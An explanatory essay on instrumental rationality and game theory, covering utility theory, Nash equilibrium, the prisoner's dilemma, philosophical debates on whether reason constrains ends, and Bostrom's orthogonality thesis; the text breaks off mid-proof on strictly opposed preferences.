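# Instrumental rationality with arbitrary ends: when consistent agents with different goals fight, bargain or coexist

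## What does it mean to be rational about means when the ends are given?

Instrumental rationality means taking suitable means to one's ends, given one's beliefs. An end is something an agent wants for its own sake. An agent is anything that has preferences and acts on them, such as a person, a firm or a country. On one influential view, reason governs only the choice of means, and an agent may have any ends at all. Two agents can then both reason without a mistake and still want things that cannot both happen. Philosophers, economists and political scientists have asked what such agents will do, and whether fighting can ever be the rational choice for both. They mostly use decision theory, which studies how one agent should choose, and game theory, which studies choices whose results also depend on what other agents choose.

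### Coherence and reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) distinguishes two readings of "What would it be rational for her to do?" The question can be about what would make her beliefs, intentions and actions fit together, or about what she has reason to do, which is what people usually want to know when they deliberate or seek advice.

The answers can differ, as the encyclopedia's example of a madman shows. His strongest desire is to start a nuclear war, and he knows that he will do so if, and only if, he forms the intention to press a certain button. Pressing it fits everything else he wants and believes. He ought to press it according to desire-based theories, in which an agent's reasons come from what the agent most wants. He presumably ought not to according to value-based theories, in which reasons come from what is worth achieving independently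 of anyone's desires. Philosophers still dispute whether reason can rule out an end like his. But both sides can accept that his planning is sound, and anyone who has to deal with him would be unwise to assume otherwise.

Coherence in this sense requires little. An agent violates it by intending an end, believing that she will achieve it only if she intends some means, and failing to intend that means. Someone who intends to go to Alaska can coherently refuse to fly if she thinks she could also go by sea. Even an agent who believes that only one means will work has more than one way to be coherent. Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that this requires killing a rival. If coherence simply required him to intend the killing, his wish for power would be enough to make murder something he ought to intend, which is hard to accept. The philosopher John Broome and others therefore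 read the requirement as a ban on combining the intention and the belief with a failure to intend the means. The ruler can satisfy it by giving up the intention to stay in power, revising his belief about what it takes, or intending the killing. Critics have found problems with this reading too. If it is right, though, an agent who finds that an end can only be achieved by fighting can rationally give up the end instead.

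Instrumental rationality also depends on the agent's beliefs, so a rational agent can do badly by its own ends simply because it is misinformed. Suppose a woman wants a gin and tonic and mixes tonic with what she believes is gin, but the bottle holds petrol. Her action is coherent given her belief, but it will not get her the drink she wants.

### Turning preferences into numbers

The madman is easy to describe because one desire outweighs all his others. Most agents want many things, have to give up some of one to get more of another, and cannot be sure what their actions will bring about. To describe them, decision theory starts from their preferences, which are judgements that one option is more desirable than another, and requires only that these be consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) calls this a minimal account of rationality because it leaves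 aside which desires are appropriate.

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory, set out conditions on an agent's preferences over outcomes and over gambles between outcomes. There are four main ones:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, finds C at least as good as A.
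- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good, to the agent, as having B for certain.
- Independence: if the agent finds B at least as good as A, then putting B in A's place in a gamble, with everything else the same, never makes the gamble worse.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent meets these conditions exactly when someone could assign a number to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of the numbers for its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The assignment of numbers is the agent's utility function.

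The encyclopedia's worked example is about holidays. An agent prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. That ranking does not yet tell us whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam, so we offer gambles. Suppose she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. Bangkok must then be worth what the gamble is worth:

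1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4

Her other choices among these holidays follow. She should keep Bangkok if she is offered a 60 percent chance of Cardiff (and otherwise Amsterdam), because 0.6 is less than 0.75, but she should gamble if the chance of Cardiff is 80 percent.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we had put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would have been at 4, three quarters of the way up. The 60 percent gamble would be worth 3.4 and the 80 percent gamble 4.2, so she would make the same two choices. In general, multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a positive number and adding a constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, gives another utility function that represents the same preferences.

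Because of this freedom, utility functions give no way to compare one agent with another. Suppose two people both rank the holidays as above and are both indifferent at the same 3/4. Their utility functions can be identical, yet one may be thrilled to go to Cardiff while the other thinks it only the least bad option. Their preferences, even over every possible gamble, would not reveal this difference. So "she wants it more than he does" has no meaning in the theory without some further assumption, and neither does adding up two agents' utilities to find the best outcome overall.

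### How much consistency to expect

The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump argument. Imagine an agent who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, but strictly prefers A to C. She starts with A and is willing to swap it for B, then B for C. She will then pay a little to swap C for A. She now has what she started with, minus the payment, and a trader could repeat the cycle. The objection is that she ends up worse off by her own standards, not that she wants the wrong things.

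The other conditions are more open to doubt. Many philosophers think a rational agent need not be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. A common weaker requirement, due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is that the gaps in an agent's preferences can be filled without creating an inconsistency. An agent violates continuity if it would not accept even the tiniest risk to one end, however large the gain in another, and a single utility number cannot represent its preferences. Many people say they would accept no chance of death, however small, for ten dollars, but the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

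Independence faces the best-known counterexample, which the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. It involves two versions of a draw from 100 numbered tickets. In the first, people choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. In the second, they choose between a gamble in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 and one in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, with the rest paying nothing in either case. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first version and the chance of $2,500 in the second. The versions differ only in what 66 of the tickets pay, and within each version those tickets pay the same under both options, so by independence they should not affect the choice. People who choose this way have no von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function, at least if money is all that matters to them, and many of them see nothing wrong with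 their choices on reflection. The theory's consistent agent is therefore an idealisation that some sensible people do not fit.

### What utility can represent

None of the four conditions mentions the agent's own welfare. A utility function can represent the preferences of a miser, a parent who would give up anything for a child, a conservationist who wants a species of beetle to survive long after her own death, or someone who wants the number of pebbles on a certain beach to be odd. Economists call such agents "self-interested", a term that is easily misunderstood. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham explain in their lecture slides, *Self-Interested Agents and Utility Theory*, that it means "not that they want to harm others or only care about themselves". It means only that each agent has its own view of which states of the world it likes, and acts on that view.

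Theorists disagree about what preferences are. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson redefined utility without reference to inner feelings. On the account that grew from this, an agent's utility is whatever its behaviour suggests it consistently acts to make more probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* says this reading is attractive because it lets the same mathematics apply to a bear, a bee, a firm or a country. The drawback is that "agents maximise their utility" becomes true by definition. Most philosophers, and many decision theorists, instead take preferences to be judgements that explain behaviour. The results about fighting and bargaining require only that preferences be consistent, which both readings allow.

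### Games and equilibrium

An agent has a comparatively simple problem when its surroundings do not react to its plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a river and three bridges. One is safe, falling rocks kill one in ten of those who cross the second, and cobras kill one in five on the third. Anyone who wants to live takes the safe bridge. Now suppose the traveller is a fugitive, and an armed pursuer on the far bank will shoot if she is waiting at the bridge the fugitive takes. The safe bridge is the obvious choice, so the pursuer will expect it. That favours the bridge with the falling rocks, but the pursuer can work this out too. She can follow any argument that singles out one bridge for the fugitive, and wait there. A situation in which an agent has to anticipate how others will respond is a game.

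The mathematician John Nash supplied the standard solution to the regress. His two-page note *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) described an equilibrium as a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best reply to all the others, so no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. A strategy may be "mixed", meaning that the player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. In the bridge example, suppose the fugitive cares only about surviving and the pursuer only about the fugitive's death. In equilibrium the fugitive takes the safe bridge with a probability of about 30 percent, the rocks with 33 and the cobras with 37, while the pursuer waits at them with probabilities of about 40, 34 and 26 percent. Every bridge then offers the fugitive the same chance of survival, roughly 60 percent, and the pursuer does equally well waiting at any of them. The fugitive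 is most likely to choose the cobras, because the pursuer is least likely to be there.

A year later Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gave a neater proof that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium. Nash defined a rule that takes any set of mixed strategies, one for each player, and shifts each player's probabilities towards any options that would do better than that player's current strategy. A theorem of topology guarantees that the rule leaves at least one set of strategies unchanged. That set is an equilibrium, because no player has an option that would do better.

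A game's equilibria do not always predict what rational players will do. One of Nash's small examples has an equilibrium that gives both players a payoff of 1 and another that gives both 0. According to a second encyclopedia article, *Game Theory*, even in some games with only one equilibrium, rational players who know each other to be rational may choose strategies outside it.

### The prisoner's dilemma

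In some games, however, the reasoning is short and the result unwelcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) includes a version about caps. Bill has a blue cap and would rather have a red one. Rose has a red cap and would rather have a blue one. Both would like two caps best of all, and no cap least. Each must decide, without any binding agreement, whether to give their cap to the other or keep it. Let two caps be worth 5, the preferred colour alone 3, the other colour alone 1, and no cap 0. Bill's payoff comes first in each cell:

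| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Bill gives | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Bill keeps | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Rose gives, Bill gets 5 by keeping and 3 by giving. If Rose keeps, he gets 1 by keeping and 0 by giving. Keeping is better for him whatever she does, and the same holds for her. So both keep and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had given. Neither needs to know the other's preferences to reason this way. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the RAND Corporation, studied a game of this form in 1950. It is called the prisoner's dilemma, after a story by the mathematician Albert Tucker in which two prisoners each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both stayed silent.

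Rational players both keep their caps, because that is the only equilibrium, but the outcome is inefficient because both would prefer the exchange. Efficiency in this sense is a weak standard, and the other three outcomes all meet it. Even the one in which Rose has both caps and Bill has none is efficient, because any change that helped him would make her worse off.

The verdict does not depend on comparing Bill's payoffs with Rose's. Multiplying all of Rose's payoffs by 100 leaves her preferences unchanged, so she still does better by keeping, and both still prefer the exchange. But the rescaling changes which outcome has the highest total payoff, even though nothing about Bill or Rose has changed. With the original numbers, the exchange has the highest total, 6 against 5 for the outcome in which Rose takes both caps. After the rescaling, the exchange has a total of 303 and the outcome in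 which Rose takes both caps has 500.

Two rational agents can settle on an outcome they both dislike because, in an equilibrium, neither can do better by their own ends by changing strategy alone, even though both might do better by changing together. Rose's ends matter to Bill only as a clue to what she will do, unless he also cares how she fares. In that case, his payoffs should already include that concern, and the game may be a different one. Selfishness isn't the cause, since the same ranking of outcomes would lead to the same result if the caps were grants and Bill and Rose were two charities that cared nothing for themselves.

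### Two things called conflict

The word "conflict" can refer to what agents want or to what they do. *Theories Of Conflict*, by Galtung, one of the founders of peace research, uses it for "actors in pursuit of incompatible goals". In that sense, two states that claim the same island are in conflict even if they only exchange letters. It is clearer to call this a difference in preferences and to keep "costly fight" for a conflict that destroys something each side values, as wars, strikes and lawsuits usually do.

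Bill and Rose like different colours, which makes a trade possible, but each would also gladly take the other's cap for nothing. When both keep their caps, they miss the trade but destroy nothing, so an inefficient outcome need not be a fight.

A sharper difference in preferences does not always make agents more belligerent either. In *Conflict, interest and strategy*, Mohr and Hausken (1996) criticised a measure of conflict by the political scientist Robert Axelrod because it captured only how far the parties' interests clashed. They studied games in which two players, with two options each, struggle over which of several equilibria to settle on, and they measured how inclined each player was to challenge the other or give way. Players were more inclined to challenge when they valued future payoffs more highly, but not necessarily when their preferences were more incompatible.

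## Does reason rule out any ends?

The madman who wants a nuclear war more than anything else can have consistent preferences. If his end is still a mistake, better reasoning might lead him to give it up, and some conflicts between agents would come from errors that one of them could correct. If it isn't a mistake, others can argue him out of it only by changing his beliefs or appealing to something else he wants. In the eighteenth century, David Hume and Immanuel Kant gave opposing accounts of what reason can demand, and most later positions descend from theirs.

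### Hume on desires and truth

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume claimed that neither extreme selfishness nor extreme altruism is contrary to reason. On his view, a person can prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, or accept total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest unease, without acting against reason.

The argument depends on a narrow account of reason as the discovery of truth and falsehood. Hume holds that desires, unlike beliefs, don't represent the world, so they can't be true or false, and reason gives no grounds to approve or reject them. People sometimes want things because they are misinformed, but on this view the fault lies in the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a driver who wants to get to Memphis and stays on the northbound 95 because they falsely believe it leads there. Hume would call the driver's belief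 unreasonable, but not the intention to stay on the road.

Taken literally, this goes well beyond the idea that reason governs only the choice of means. Jean Hampton, Elijah Millgram and Christine Korsgaard all read Hume as denying that practical reason makes any demands at all, even the demand to take the means to one's ends. Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer what one admits is one's own lesser good. Kieran Setiya has objected to this sceptical reading. If the sceptical reading is right, Hume did not hold the view philosophers usually call "Humean", that practical reason is wholly instrumental.

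John Broome's example of a hotel fire shows why the sceptical view is hard to accept. A man knows that the hotel is burning and that he can escape only if he decides to go through the open window. He intends to live, yet he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames reach him. He has no false beliefs, so Hume would have to say either that nobody could behave like this or that it is not irrational. The driver poses the opposite difficulty because his plan is as coherent as that of the woman who mistook petrol for gin.

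### Reasons that start from desires

Philosophers who claim to follow Hume generally keep the instrumental requirement. In their desire-based theories, they weigh an agent's desires together, so they can still criticise some aims. Suppose a man wants health above all but intends, out of habit, to smoke. On these theories he ought not to, because smoking works against what he most wants. But this criticism rests entirely on his other desires, so it would not apply to a man who cared nothing for health or for anything that health makes possible.

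Bernard Williams gave an influential account of this kind in *Internal and external reasons*, first published in 1979. He started from a model in which a person has a reason to act if the act will serve one of their desires. He called this model "certainly too simple" and revised it so that reasons depend on a person's "subjective motivational set", which includes their desires, loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and dispositions to value things. In the revised model, a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them from that set to the conclusion that they should do it.

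Williams called such reasons internal. An external reason would apply to someone whatever their motivational set contained, and Williams did not think anyone had reasons like that. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998) contrasts this with Kant's view that pure reason can tell me something is right, and that knowing this is enough to give me a reason to do it.

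Suppose a ruler is planning an invasion that will kill thousands of civilians. On Williams's account, their deaths give him a reason to stop only if he could reach the decision to stop by deliberating soundly from something he already cares about, such as the civilians, his religion or his reputation. If nothing he cares about would lead him to that decision, other people can still think him cruel and resist him, but it would be false to say that he has a reason to stop.

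### What willing an end involves

Kant distinguished hypothetical commands from categorical ones. "If you intend to go to law school, take the entrance exam" is hypothetical, because it doesn't apply to anyone who has no end that the exam would serve. "If someone is drowning nearby, offer assistance" is categorical. It applies to people whatever their ends are, and Kant thought it also gives all of them a reason to help. Philippa Foot pointed out in 1972 that a command can apply to people without giving them a reason to obey it. A club rule, for example, can apply to members who have no wish or reason to follow it.

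Kant thought that hypothetical imperatives needed little explanation, since anyone who fully wills an end also wills the necessary means within their power. This applies to a poisoner as much as to a doctor. Korsgaard argues that willing an end involves more than wanting it. Plenty of people would like a BMW without being committed to working for one, but she writes that "willing an end just is committing yourself to realizing the end". To make that commitment, she argues, a person must take the end to be good in some sense and think there is a reason to pursue it. If she is right, an agent cannot treat its ends as brute facts about itself and reason only about how to achieve them.

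But people sometimes pursue ends in which they see nothing good. A smoker who sees nothing good in the next cigarette can still plan well or badly to get one, and Korsgaard's account has trouble explaining what would be wrong with planning badly. She also argues that someone who always let timidity, idleness or depression get in the way would never really will anything. There would be only a succession of desires, with no agent choosing among them. Critics reply that this might show why nobody can always fail to take the means to their ends, but not why any single failure is irrational.

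Even if willing an end does mean taking it to be good, a conqueror can take conquest to be good. To show that reason rules out conquest, a Kantian has to show that valuing one's own ends rationally commits one to valuing other people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, Kantian constructivists hold that moral obligations are rooted in our nature as rational agents and therefore bind every rational being. If they are right, two fully rational agents could still have many different ends, but neither could coherently regard the other as a mere obstacle.

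### Can purely instrumental reason stand alone?

Rationalists such as Hampton and Korsgaard also argue that the instrumental view undermines itself. Stephen Finlay sets out their argument in *Against All Reason?* but rejects its conclusion. Someone who thinks that every practical "ought" depends on a desire usually thinks that people ought to take the means to their ends. That "ought" can't depend on any particular desire, because it applies to people whatever they desire. Even if everyone happened to want to take the means to their ends, the requirement wouldn't depend on that desire, because it would still apply without it. Rationalists conclude that the instrumentalist has accepted one command of pure reason, and so has no principled ground for refusing to consider others, such as Kant's moral law.

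If the instrumental requirement is real, this refutes the claim that all practical requirements come from desires, but it does not show that reason makes any demands about ends. The madman meets the requirement by pressing his button. A person can accept a rule against self-contradiction without accepting any rule about what to talk about. Similarly, an instrumentalist can accept this requirement and wait for a separate argument before accepting one about ends.

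Finlay takes the more radical view that there is no such requirement. He argues that people must be able to violate a genuine command of reason, and that any reasoner must be able to recognise it as legitimate. He tries to state the instrumental requirement so that it passes both tests. It can't apply to everything a person desires, because someone might value world peace, believe that only the slaughter of half the world's population would bring it about, and reasonably go on valuing it while doing nothing. So it must apply only to ends that people will, in some stronger sense than desiring them. But if willing an end includes pursuing it, a person who refuses the only means she believes will work no longer wills the end, and so she has violated nothing. On this view the man on the windowsill has stopped pursuing his survival, whatever he tells himself. That is hard to believe of everyone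 who behaves like him, since grief, rage and distraction seem to stop people from acting on ends they still have.

Other philosophers have used a puzzle that Lewis Carroll published in 1895 to argue that the instrumental requirement has a special status. A tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but not its conclusion. Achilles adds a premise stating that if the others are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise accepts this too, but still won't draw the conclusion, however many such premises Achilles adds. Giving the man on the windowsill the extra end of being instrumentally rational would be just as useless, because his trouble is that he doesn't take the means to his ends. James Dreier infers that nobody can respond to reasons without accepting instrumental rationality, and that the only ultimate reasons are therefore instrumental. The last step doesn't follow, because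 even if an agent must be able to reason from ends to means before it can respond to any reason, that leaves open which ends it has reason to pursue.

A simpler version of the worry is that reasons for means have to start somewhere. A doctor's reason to operate comes from her reason to save the patient, and without that reason, she would have no such reason to operate. But desire-based and value-based theories each supply a starting point, so the need for one doesn't favour either theory. Game theory can predict how the madman will bargain so long as he tends to take the means to his ends, whether or not he has any reason to.

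### Pain on future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an end can be irrational without appealing to morality. He described a man who cares a great deal, and equally, about all his future pleasures and pains, except those on future Tuesdays, which he doesn't care about at all. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. When Tuesday comes, he minds what is happening to him as much as anyone would. He has no theory or false beliefs about Tuesdays. If rationality required only consistent preferences and beliefs, there would be nothing wrong with him, but most people who hear of the case think there is.

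In *Examples of irrational desires* (2007), Richard Chappell tries to explain what is wrong with the man's preference. He argues that it treats like cases differently for no reason, and that a more unified set of desires would cover Tuesdays too. He says the same of another of Parfit's characters, who cares about other people's suffering only if they are within a mile of him. Chappell accepts arbitrary choices of means, since a charity that can't help everyone may have to draw a line somewhere, but he objects to someone who thinks, at the deepest level, that people beyond the line matter less. He hopes to show that the amoralist, who values himself and a few friends, would also have a more coherent set of desires if he valued people in general.

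One reader of Chappell's post objected that this reasoning has no obvious stopping point. If caring about every day is more coherent than caring about six days in seven, then caring about every person is more coherent than caring about oneself, and caring about every organism is more coherent still. The most uniform preference would be indifference between all outcomes. Chappell replied that some distinctions matter. Preferring happiness to misery isn't arbitrary in the way that preferring Tuesday pains to Wednesday pains is. That reply is reasonable, but it changes the argument, because the case against the man's indifference no longer rests on coherence alone and now depends on a judgement about which differences are worth caring about. Defenders of value-based theories think people can make such judgements correctly, and the desire-based theorist doubts it.

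Sharon Street defended the Tuesday man in 2009. Chappell's reply, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), describes the two versions of him that she distinguished. In one, his preferences change at midnight. On Monday he is glad to have booked an agonising operation for the next day, and on Tuesday he tries to get out of it. He is rather like two agents with different ends who take turns in one body, each working against the other, and that may be what seems wrong with him. In the other version, he is still indifferent when Tuesday comes. Street imagines that he feels detached from pain, like a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals, and once we picture this in detail he no longer seems so irrational.

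Chappell thinks the detached man seems sane only because he doesn't really suffer on Tuesdays. So he proposes a choice between intense suffering next Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. The man would be brainwashed into thinking that Tuesday was Wednesday, so the detachment would never set in. If he chooses Wednesday, he was never truly indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit said. This is a better test, because only its date now counts in favour of the worse suffering. But someone who doesn't already find choosing Tuesday irrational will find no contradiction in the man's preferences.

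### The ideally coherent Caligula

Street uses such eccentrics to defend Humean constructivism. On this view, a person has a reason to do something if the judgement that she does would survive scrutiny in light of all her other judgements about reasons. No particular value has to survive in everyone. Critics object with the case of an ideally coherent Caligula, a version of the Roman emperor who values torturing people for fun and whose other values and beliefs all fit with this. Allan Gibbard had used Caligula against Korsgaard in 1999. Kantians have to say that such a Caligula is impossible, while realists, who think that moral truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes, can say that he is possible but wrong. Street accepts that he is possible and that he has reason to torture.

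The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought this implication repugnant enough to count decisively in favour of realism. *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a blog post on Street's paper of the same name, summarises her answer. Real people are very unlikely to be so coherent, so the view gives little support to real torturers, whose cruelty probably clashes with other things they value. If we could imagine the coherent Caligula in full detail, his reasons might seem less counterintuitive. His reasons are also his alone, so they don't oblige anyone else to share his values or stop condemning him, and we would be within our rights to prevent him from acting on them.

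The point about prevention matters most for conflict. Neither Street's Caligula nor the victims who fight back make a mistake by their own standards. A realist would add that Caligula is wrong and the victims are right, but that won't change what either side does unless Caligula can come to see it.

*Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes a familiar complaint about Street's view, that it creates too many reasons, as with Caligula, and too few, since someone who saw no reason to save a drowning child might have none, even if he could do it without any sacrifice. The paper adds the case of a muddled diner who judges both that he ought to choose the soup over the salad and that he ought to choose the salad over the soup. For Street, judgements that plainly contradict each other don't count as judgements, so neither creates a reason. It seems to follow that the diner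 has no reason to eat either dish, even though either would be a good lunch. Street can settle some conflicts by asking which judgement the person holds more deeply. For example, someone with a nut allergy who wants both a long life and a bowl of chilli with nuts should skip the chilli. But this test doesn't help when the person holds both judgements equally weakly.

### Would intelligent agents agree on ends?

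If reason rules out some ends, two agents who start with different ends will come to agree only if they can detect their mistakes and are moved to correct them. Street's main argument against realism casts doubt on whether they can detect them. She argues that evolution and culture explain people's moral beliefs without any appeal to moral truths that exist independently of anyone's attitudes, so it would be a striking coincidence if those beliefs were true. Realists reject her conclusion that there are no such truths, but those who agree that moral truths cause nothing need another explanation of why agents with different histories would all find them.

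Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gives the best-known statement of the view that intelligence and ends can vary independently. According to its orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom is writing about advanced artificial agents, but the idea is close to Hume's. "Final goal" means what this report calls an end, and "intelligence" means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means. The thesis is about which agents are possible, and does not imply that all combinations are equally likely or that building an agent with a particular end would be easy.

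A blog essay, *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, challenges the thesis on realist grounds. It argues that if the man who ignores future Tuesdays were fully rational, he would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. Likewise, a vastly more intelligent agent whose only goal was to make paperclips should see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't. It would be odd if such an agent could master calculus and every other abstract subject but not ethics. The essay also argues that a built-in desire for paperclips wouldn't prevent this discovery, because people overcome evolved instincts by reflecting on them. The author puts the probability that the thesis is true at about 50 percent.

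Chappell agrees that ignoring future Tuesdays is irrational, but replied in a comment that this is no reason to reject the thesis. An agent can be intelligent, in roughly the sense of weighing evidence well and avoiding contradictions, and still fail to respond to what matters. That failure is closer to a lack of wisdom. Chappell compares the possible sets of beliefs to a spider's web with many centres, each a highly coherent and defensible outlook. Reasoning makes a thinker's beliefs more coherent and so moves the thinker towards a nearby centre, but nothing distinguishes the true centre from the others. Thinkers who start in different places can each reason well and end up further apart.

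The orthogonality thesis can therefore be true even if some ends are irrational, because an agent can be very good at choosing means while being irrational about ends. As another commenter pointed out, replying that a sufficiently intelligent agent would also be rational about ends assumes what the essay set out to prove. Even an agent that believed its end was worthless might pursue it anyway, much as the smoker does. Bostrom argues that an agent of any intelligence could be motivated to pursue any course of action if it had standing desires strong enough to override its others.

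The realist essay makes a better case about what is likely than about what is possible. Learning some facts does tend to change people's ends. Someone who vividly imagines living as a slave will probably be less inclined to support slavery. One commenter noted that an anti-realist can accept this, since it may only show how human minds work. Two human enemies may therefore grow less hostile as they come to understand each other better. Whether agents with very different minds would do the same depends on how those minds work, and the existence of moral truths would not settle it.

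Agents who agree about which ends are irrational can still want incompatible things. The man in Parfit's example does not care about pain he will suffer on future Tuesdays. Correcting this attitude would make him care about his own suffering on every day of the week, but it would not make him care about anyone else's. Two patients who rationally dread an operation next Tuesday can still both want the last dose of anaesthetic.

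## When do different ends put agents in conflict?

The two patients have the same kind of end, freedom from pain, and they clash only because one dose is left. Whether agents conflict depends on their circumstances as well as their ends, and agents with nothing in common may get along better than agents who are very similar.

### Different, competing and opposed ends

Suppose a conservationist wants a species of beetle to survive, and her neighbour wants the number of pebbles on a certain beach to be odd. These ends are different but don't conflict, because he can remove a pebble without harming a beetle. They start to compete if both people need something scarce, such as a grant that will pay for a beetle reserve or a pebble survey but not both. Each then objects only to the other's use of the grant, not to the other's end. Now suppose a third person wants the number of pebbles to be even.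 This end is directly opposed to the neighbour's, because one is achieved exactly when the other isn't, so no grant could be large enough to satisfy both people.

Thomas Hobbes traced much human conflict to scarcity. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that people are roughly equal in ability, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others. This equality gives them equal hope of getting what they want, so two people who want something they cannot both enjoy become enemies and try to destroy or subdue each other. Someone who plants crops and builds a good house can expect others to band together and take them. Hobbes also listed fear of attack and the desire for glory as causes of quarrel. The desire for glory comes closer to putting people's ends in direct opposition, at least when glory means ranking above someone else.

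In Hobbes's story about the farm, the farmer and the invaders want the same farm because they all want food and shelter. None of them needs strange or wicked ends for this to happen. Having different ends can even help, as Bill and Rose could both gain by exchanging caps only because they liked different colours.

### Shared principles and separate aims

Two people can accept the same principle without wanting the same outcome. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit called a theory agent-neutral if it gives everyone common aims, and agent-relative if it gives different people different aims. Any number of people can share the aim that no child goes hungry. The aim that *my* child does not go hungry refers to the agent, so it is a different aim for each parent. If there is only enough food for one child, two parents who agree completely about what parents should do will still each want it for their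 own child.

Egoism, the view that each person should do what is best for themselves, has the same structure. Two egoists could agree on every question in philosophy and still both want the last dose of anaesthetic. In Kant's example, King Francis I of France is supposed to have pledged that he wanted exactly what his brother Charles wanted, which was Milan.

Converting an opponent to one's own principles therefore ends a conflict only if those principles give both people the same goal. Two people who want as few hungry children as possible, no matter whose children they are, may argue about how to achieve this, but they have no reason to deceive each other about it. Two people converted to egoism do have reason to deceive each other, because each is pursuing their own interests.

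Agent-relative aims can create a prisoner's dilemma even when no one is selfish. Parfit imagined two parents who cannot communicate. Each can either give their own child a benefit or enable the other parent to give their own child a somewhat larger one. Whatever the other parent does, each does better for their own child by choosing the smaller benefit. But if both do so, both children end up worse off than if each parent had helped the other.

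### How concern for others changes the game

An agent's ends also determine which game it is playing. Suppose the payoffs from the game with the caps, 5, 3, 1 and 0, are now in thousands of dollars, which, unlike utilities, can be added across people. Suppose also that each player values their own money plus *a* times the other's. At *a* = 0 they care only about their own money, at *a* = 1 they care equally about both players' money, and if *a* is negative they value the other's losses.

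If the other player gives, giving is worth 3 + 3*a* and keeping is worth 5, so giving is better when *a* is above 2/3. If the other player keeps, giving is worth 5*a* and keeping is worth 1 + *a*, so giving is better when *a* is above 1/4. The table lists what each outcome is worth to a player at four values of *a*.

| Weight *a* | Both give | Player gives, other keeps | Player keeps, other gives | Both keep |
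|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

A little goodwill does not change what the players do. If each values the other's dollar at 20 cents, both still keep rather than give, and they regret the result slightly more than egoists would. If each values it at more than two-thirds of a dollar, giving is best whatever the other does, and the dilemma disappears.

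When *a* is between 1/4 and 2/3, each player does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. At *a* = 1/2, there is one equilibrium in which Bill gives and Rose keeps, and another in which the reverse happens. Each would rather be the one who keeps, because keeping is worth 5 and giving only 2.5. So two people who care quite a lot about each other can still struggle over who makes the sacrifice. There is also an equilibrium in which each independently gives with probability 2/3, so both keep with probability 1/9.

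Ill will leaves the dilemma in place until it is as strong as self-interest. For any *a* between −1 and 1/4, both players keep, though both would have preferred to exchange. At *a* = −1, each cares only about finishing ahead of the other. They finish level whether both give or both keep, so keeping is no longer worse for both. Below −1, they prefer that both keep. When spite is this strong, the outcome is no longer inefficient because the players gain nothing by cooperating, which also leaves them less to bargain over.

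### What strict opposition requires

At *a* = −1 the two players' payoffs always add up to zero. This condition is very demanding, though people often talk as if all conflicts met it. Two agents have strictly opposed preferences if they rank all options, including gambles, in opposite order.

Two agents can rank the outcomes in opposite orders and still agree on some choices. Suppose the traveller who put Cardiff at 1, Bangkok at 3/4 and Amsterdam at 0 has to go on holiday with a man who puts Amsterdam at 1, Bangkok at 1/2 and Cardiff at 0. Both would prefer Bangkok to a gamble with a 60 percent chance of Cardiff and a 40 percent chance of Amsterdam, because the gamble is worth only 0.6 to her and 0.4 to him. If he put Bangkok at 0.1 instead, both would prefer a gamble with an 80 percent chance of Cardiff and a 20 percent chance of Amsterdam, which is worth 0.8 to her and 0.2 to him. Their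 preferences would be completely opposed only if he put Bangkok at exactly 1/4.

Two agents have utility functions *u* and *v* over finitely many outcomes, and neither agent is indifferent between all of them. If there is no pair of gambles where both agents prefer the same one, then *v* must equal a constant minus a positive multiple of *u*.

To prove this, let B and W be the first agent's best and worst outcomes, and set *u*(B) = 1 and *u*(W) = 0.

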